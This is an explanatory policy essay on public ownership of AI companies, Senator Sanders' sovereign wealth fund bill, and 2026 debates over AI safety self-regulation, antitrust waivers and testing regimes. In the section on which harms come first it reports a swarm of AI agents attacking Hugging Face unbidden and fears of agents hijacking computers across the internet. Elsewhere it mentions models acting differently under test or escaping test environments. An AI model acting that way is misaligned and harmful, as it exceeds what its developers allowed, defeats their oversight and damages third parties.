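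They still oppose waiting for a better government. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation began under Herbert Hoover as a patchwork relief program, and Franklin Roosevelt turned it into a major investor in housing, energy and infrastructure. A later president could inherit the shares the government acquired under Trump and use them differently. Intel shows how much depends on that president. Sebastian Mallaby, a co-host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, says Intel's share price has risen almost 400 percent since the government bought its stake, while the company has cut about 15 percent of its workforce.

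### What 5 percent and 50 percent would yield

Imagine an AI company worth $800 billion that pays $8 billion a year in dividends and gives each ordinary share one vote.

| Public holding | Value on paper | Yearly dividends | Votes | Power when voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, non-voting | $40 billion | $0.4 billion | 0% | None |
| 5%, voting | $40 billion | $0.4 billion | 5% | Can tip a close vote |
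| 50%, voting | $400 billion | $4 billion | 50% | Can block any majority decision, but cannot pass one |

A 50 percent holding yields ten times the income of a 5 percent holding, but that is still only about $12 a year for each American. The difference in control is much greater, because a 50 percent owner has a veto and a 5 percent owner can usually do little more than persuade. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose framework Senator Sanders used, expect a voluntary deal between Trump and Altman to produce non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, which a later administration could give up.

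A government that owns half of a company's shares may hold less than half the votes, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder has 100 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 900 million with one vote each. If the government received a billion new one-vote shares, it would own half the company but hold only 34 percent of the votes. The senator's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), avoids this by taking half of every class of share.

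The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. They would issue new shares to a public fund until it owned half. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as large a portion of the company. The fund would also receive half of most later share issues, including those used to compensate employees.

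Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. They could not own AI shares, would have to publish their votes every quarter, and could not work for a covered company for five years after leaving. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. If one party held all three offices, it could take four seats and choose who filled the other three. That protection is too weak given Wilkins and Tucker's worries about a captured government.

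The expected dividends would also not cover the promised payments. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year, several times the dividends that Wilkins and Tucker expect. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, but it does not specify where the rest of the money would come from.

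In the imaginary company, paying out 5 percent of the $400 billion holding would take $20 billion a year, and dividends cover only $4 billion. To raise the other $16 billion, the fund would have to sell 4 percent of its shares each year, which would reduce its stake from 50 percent to about 33 percent after ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest regular sales and say the stake is large enough for the fund to keep its influence. At 33 percent it would still have influence, but it could no longer block ordinary votes. Unless dividends grow a great deal, these shares probably can't give the public both large payments and lasting control.

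### Objections to government as a shareholder

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share Senator Bernie Sanders' goals but think ownership would make government dependent on the companies. If Nvidia's value doubled, so would the value of the public's stake, and officials would have a reason to promote chip sales and avoid strict regulation. They read Norway's record very differently from Wilkins and Tucker, arguing that the Norwegian fund's oil holdings have not made oil companies greener and have instead held back the government's own climate action. They add that US public pension funds put returns first because the law requires it.

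The bill partly addresses the pension comparison. The fund's board representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency, and shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. But voters may still want larger checks. This objection applies less to Wilkins and Tucker than to the senator, because they do not expect much money.

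Sanders and Schneier would rather tax data centers' energy use or the text that AI models process, and build a public alternative to private AI. Taxes can create dependence too, because a government that relies on taxing AI use gains when use grows. Their model for a public alternative is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and renewable energy. They admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. Until public models improve, they can set an example on transparency but will put little pressure on the leading companies.

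The American Action Forum is more worried about competition. If one owner's representatives sat on the boards of rival companies with the same instructions, the companies might compete less hard. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. It also expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and lobby for rules that keep out newcomers. The forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. It cites Section 8 of the Clayton Act, but that section concerns people who serve as directors or officers of competing companies. Many index funds own shares in rivals. The worry is still reasonable, because few investors own half of every major competitor.

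Truth on the Market's *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, adds that government would share in losses, face pressure to rescue failing companies and gain a new way to influence speech. The bill bars the fund from paying for rescues, though a later Congress could pay for one another way. The speech objection is harder to answer because Wilkins and Tucker's own example, a public director stopping misleading AI content, involves government influence over what people read. Another administration could use the same seat to suppress criticism of itself.

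The bill also covers many more companies than its supporters usually name. It applies to chips, networking equipment, data centers and advanced robots as well as large models, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls the universe of AI companies "massive". The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. That precedent supports taxes paid in goods, but taking half of a company, along with voting control, is a much bigger step.

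### Owning the companies and breaking them up

Public ownership and antimonopoly policy can conflict. If nondiscrimination rules forced the imaginary company to cut its prices and its value fell by a quarter, its customers would gain, but the public's half would lose $100 billion. The Federal Trade Commission would also be enforcing competition law against companies that another part of government half owned.

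The senator's bill is meant to do both. It would require covered companies to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part. Google, for example, could not keep its search advertising and its models in the same company. But the bill classifies chips, data centers and models as AI, so one company could still own all three and sell to rivals that depended on it, which would leave Narechania and Sitaraman's concern about power across the layers unresolved.

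The two policies fit together best where competition is unlikely to work. Narechania has argued that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Where that is true, breaking up the supplier may raise costs, and public ownership offers another way to control the supplier. In markets where firms compete, as model developers now do, a government that owns half of each firm has less reason to welcome a newcomer in which it owns nothing. Interoperability rules and public options are safer in such markets because they don't depend on how the government votes its shares.

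### The residency on AI investment

Shares give the public a say in companies that already exist, but investors decide which companies and technologies grow. The Congressional Research Service cites projections of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, and says this could draw capital away from other industries. In July 2026 the Roosevelt Institute (2026) and Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, launched a residency on how policy could steer that money. The residency covers how government can spread investment across a less concentrated AI sector, keep investors from neglecting other important industries, and ensure that AI develops safely and protects workers' rights.

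In October the Roosevelt Institute named three residents. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise works on public finance for energy and housing and writes about how the AI boom has changed infrastructure investment. Danica Yu, a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation and a former Google product developer, studies how capital markets affect the technology industry's impact on working people. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute is preparing policy responses to an AI bubble bursting. A crash would matter to the debate over public ownership because government could probably buy shares cheaply afterward, while shares it already held would lose much of their value.

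The program is small. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Good Life Resident Program*, each resident receives $3,000, works five to eight hours a month and writes one essay of about 1,500 words. The residency runs until February 2027 and ends with a public event. As of early December 2026, none of the three essays appears to have been published.

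## AI safety and the case against industry self-regulation

One of the residency's questions, whether AI develops safely, came to dominate American AI policy in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and sought a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could hold safety talks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the slowdown the same day, and on September 25 his company paused training of its most capable models. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". It provides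 for internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

### Wilkins's reply to the slowdown

*Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, accepts that the risks are real but argues against letting the companies govern themselves. Wilkins gives two reasons to be skeptical of their safety claims. First, people have limited attention for reform, and a focus on extinction may obscure more concrete and immediate harms. Second, companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors, which gets easier the scarier the risk sounds. She instead wants public power and democratic oversight that include workers and civil society.

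The evidence that attention to AI safety crowds out other concerns is mixed. That same month, California's governor signed laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, as well as the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. He vetoed other bills that labor supported, including limits on replacing mental health workers with AI, but fear of extinction is an unlikely reason for those vetoes. That fear produced no new safety law in Washington, where Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

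The worry about moats is better supported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

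But a warning can be true even if it is profitable. Coxon gave up his job to make his warning. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general-purpose models) had already signed an open letter about controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling that pace.

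Wilkins describes Amodei's plan as a set of voluntary measures, which is only partly right. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, Anthropic commits to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Amodei asks governments to require the same of other frontier AI companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Wilkins's objection fits the accord, signed two weeks after she wrote, better than it fits the essay.

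### Steele on what finance can teach

On September 23, Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the institute and a former assistant Treasury secretary, examined a more formal kind of self-regulation, the self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, with or without a public regulator above it. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) lists Google, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis among those who want an AI version.

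FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If it wants brokers to disclose a fee, it drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC for approval. If a firm then hides the fee, FINRA investigates, holds a hearing and can fine or expel the firm. The SEC can review that decision. An article in Lawfare describes the model as binding industry rules that government can approve or modify. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC's control has grown over time, so that the SEC increasingly determines the rules, though FINRA may still do much of the daily work and supply the expertise.

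The appeal of industry self-regulation for AI is speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than federal agencies write rules. An industry body could also hire people who understand the models and update a test as soon as a new model made it useless.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, agrees that AI needs more regulation and that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could supply some of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. He would therefore allow self-regulation only as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", a line quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's newsletter, *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026). For example, an AI SRO might run technical tests while a public agency set the passing standard.

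FINRA's history supports his caution. In 1996 the SEC took enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, after finding that it had failed to police dealers on its own Nasdaq market. The reforms that followed gave public representatives a majority in its governance. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives control its board. One failure does not show that SROs usually fail, but catching this one took a public regulator with the power to step in.

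AI has no such regulator in the United States. An SRO founded now would have to wait for one or operate without it, and Steele argues against the second option. Expelling a member would also be harder in AI. FINRA has thousands of members and can expel one without disturbing the market much. An AI SRO might have six, each paying a large part of its budget, and expelling Google or OpenAI would have national consequences.

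### Which harms come first

Safety-focused policy aims first to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only because of those risks, so it could not block one for wrongly denying people benefits or helping a staffing app push down nurses' pay.

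The argument for putting catastrophic risks first is that some harms, such as a pandemic, are too large to repair, whereas a state can still pay a benefit it wrongly denied. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

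The harms the Roosevelt Institute describes, by contrast, have already happened to identifiable people, such as the benefit applicants in Indiana. The contrast used to be sharper. The Hugging Face attack caused little damage, but it means AI agents acting against their developers' wishes are also a present problem.

Amodei's economic proposals are insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives to avoid layoffs, and training grants. If job losses last, he would add income support, possibly funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. These measures would slow the damage or compensate people for it, but would give workers no say in how employers use AI. The absence of unions and collective bargaining from his list is probably the widest gap between his program and the institute's.

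### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The two sides are closer on enforcement than the September argument suggests. Amodei's June proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified outsider, which could be a government agency or a private organization that government authorizes and inspects.

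| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What can happen to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies, within broad commitments | Outside auditors and an independent committee | No legal penalty |
| FINRA | The industry body, with SEC approval | The industry body, under the SEC | Fines or expulsion |
| Amodei's June proposal | Government | A public agency or authorized private testers | Government can block or reverse a release |

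In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) criticizes the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wilkins and Amodei could both accept that criticism, even though Amodei's company signed the accord.

They differ more over who takes part. Amodei's evaluators are technical specialists, while Wilkins wants workers and civil society involved. Each group can do something the other can't. A nurses' union is unlikely to notice that a model behaves differently under test, but a specialist who finds a 1 percent chance of serious harm has no special authority to decide that everyone else should accept it.

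Workers at AI companies have technical knowledge as well as a stake in the outcome. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If those employees had been able to insist on a delay without risking their jobs, worker power would have been a safety measure. This argument may be the institute's most useful contribution to the safety debate, because people can accept it without agreeing on which harms matter most.

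Public enforcement depends on a president willing to apply the law fairly. Earlier in September, Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax". A president who believes that could decline to enforce a strict law, or could use the power to block models against companies he dislikes. Amodei asks for protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and Wilkins's democratic oversight would need them too.

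### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The case for letting AI companies cooperate starts from the premise that competition discourages any one of them from slowing down on its own. Suppose two companies can each spend three extra months testing a model. If both do, each earns $10 billion. If only one does, it earns $5 billion and its rival $14 billion. If neither does, accidents and lawsuits leave each with $8 billion. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $8 billion instead of $10 billion.

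Breaking up the companies would not solve this, because splitting each of them in two would only give four companies the same choice. Antimonopoly policy alone therefore cannot make a model safe. Appeals to conscience do not work well either. An article in Lawfare cites a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all labs to pause training, but the labs carried on.

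An agreement between the companies would solve the problem, but antitrust law exists to police agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when cooperation is plainly beneficial. He thinks US policy can allow such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. Another Lawfare article suggests that Congress create safe harbors, which protect specified conduct from liability, or copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

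How much antitrust protection companies need depends on what they want to do. Telling a rival that a model has escaped its test environment has little effect on competition. Agreeing not to release anything until March gives customers a worse choice while the agreement lasts, and the companies could use the same meetings to keep prices up. A company that slows down by itself, as OpenAI did, does not need an exemption.

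Amodei called for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, found that some senators tried to attach such an exemption to unrelated legislation.

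The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says they already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver implies. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether such cooperation fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. But the legal risk is real. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the slowdown was an illegal agreement.

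A law requiring the three months of testing would remove most of the problem, because neither company in the example could gain by skipping the tests, and they would not need to make an agreement with each other. This is a strong argument for the institute's preference for public rules, and it uses the safety camp's own account of the race. But Congress has not passed such a law, and people who expect dangerous models within a year may not want to wait for one.

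### Whether strict testing protects large companies

Testing a model costs about the same whether the company is large or small. If a test costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Amodei's threshold would exempt most small developers, since they do not train models that large, but it would still cover a challenger about to catch up with the leaders, the company that matters most for competition.

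Government could soften this by paying for the tests or charging developers according to their revenue. It could also stop testers from favoring their biggest customers. The risk of capture remains if private testers depend on fees from a handful of companies, as they might under one version of Amodei's plan. It would still be unreasonable to exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small, since a virus designed with its help would be just as deadly.

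A threshold can also exempt existing products. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained in an interview, included in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as limiting it to models above a certain size, that excluded everything the company was already selling. Her complaint applies less to Amodei's proposal, because it would let the government reverse a release as well as prevent one.

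### The institute's allies

The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, share Roosevelt's focus on power, and the three have personal ties. AI Now's Amba Kak spoke at a Roosevelt event on AI and workers the day after the White House accord, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *What Will We Do About the AI economy?* (2026). One of the AI residents is a fellow at Open Markets.

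The AI Now Institute is harder on the safety movement than Wilkins is. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that work on existential risk ended up tying government more closely to the technology industry. Most of the efforts were voluntary and led by companies, and firms such as Scale AI helped the American and British safety institutes set their testing standards. This fairly describes much safety policy before 2026, but not a proposal to let government block Anthropic's models.

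Open Markets has come closest to an answer on coordination. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but their paper *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their position is compatible with Felstead's point that some cooperation between rivals is worth having, though they disagree with the companies about whether it requires an exemption.

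### Laws that both camps could support

By November Amodei had moved further towards legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), a safety-focused critic who considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

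Groups that worry about corporate power also have good reason to want legally required outside testing and liability. Testing would replace the self-policing that Wilkins and Steele object to, and liability lets injured people go to court without waiting for a regulator. But even if such a law worked perfectly, a few companies could still own all the safe models, and employers could still decide alone how to use them. Amodei worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. His example of a check on companies is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but it gives nurses and benefits staff no vote.

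The alliance could split over state law. Mowshowitz would let Congress override the states on ordinary questions such as content labeling, deepfakes and child safety, as long as states stay free to regulate frontier models. Rules on AI at work could easily be treated as ordinary questions too. Such a compromise might protect California's system for certifying AI evaluators but sacrifice the No Robo Bosses Act, a loss the Roosevelt Institute would find much harder to accept than a safety group would.
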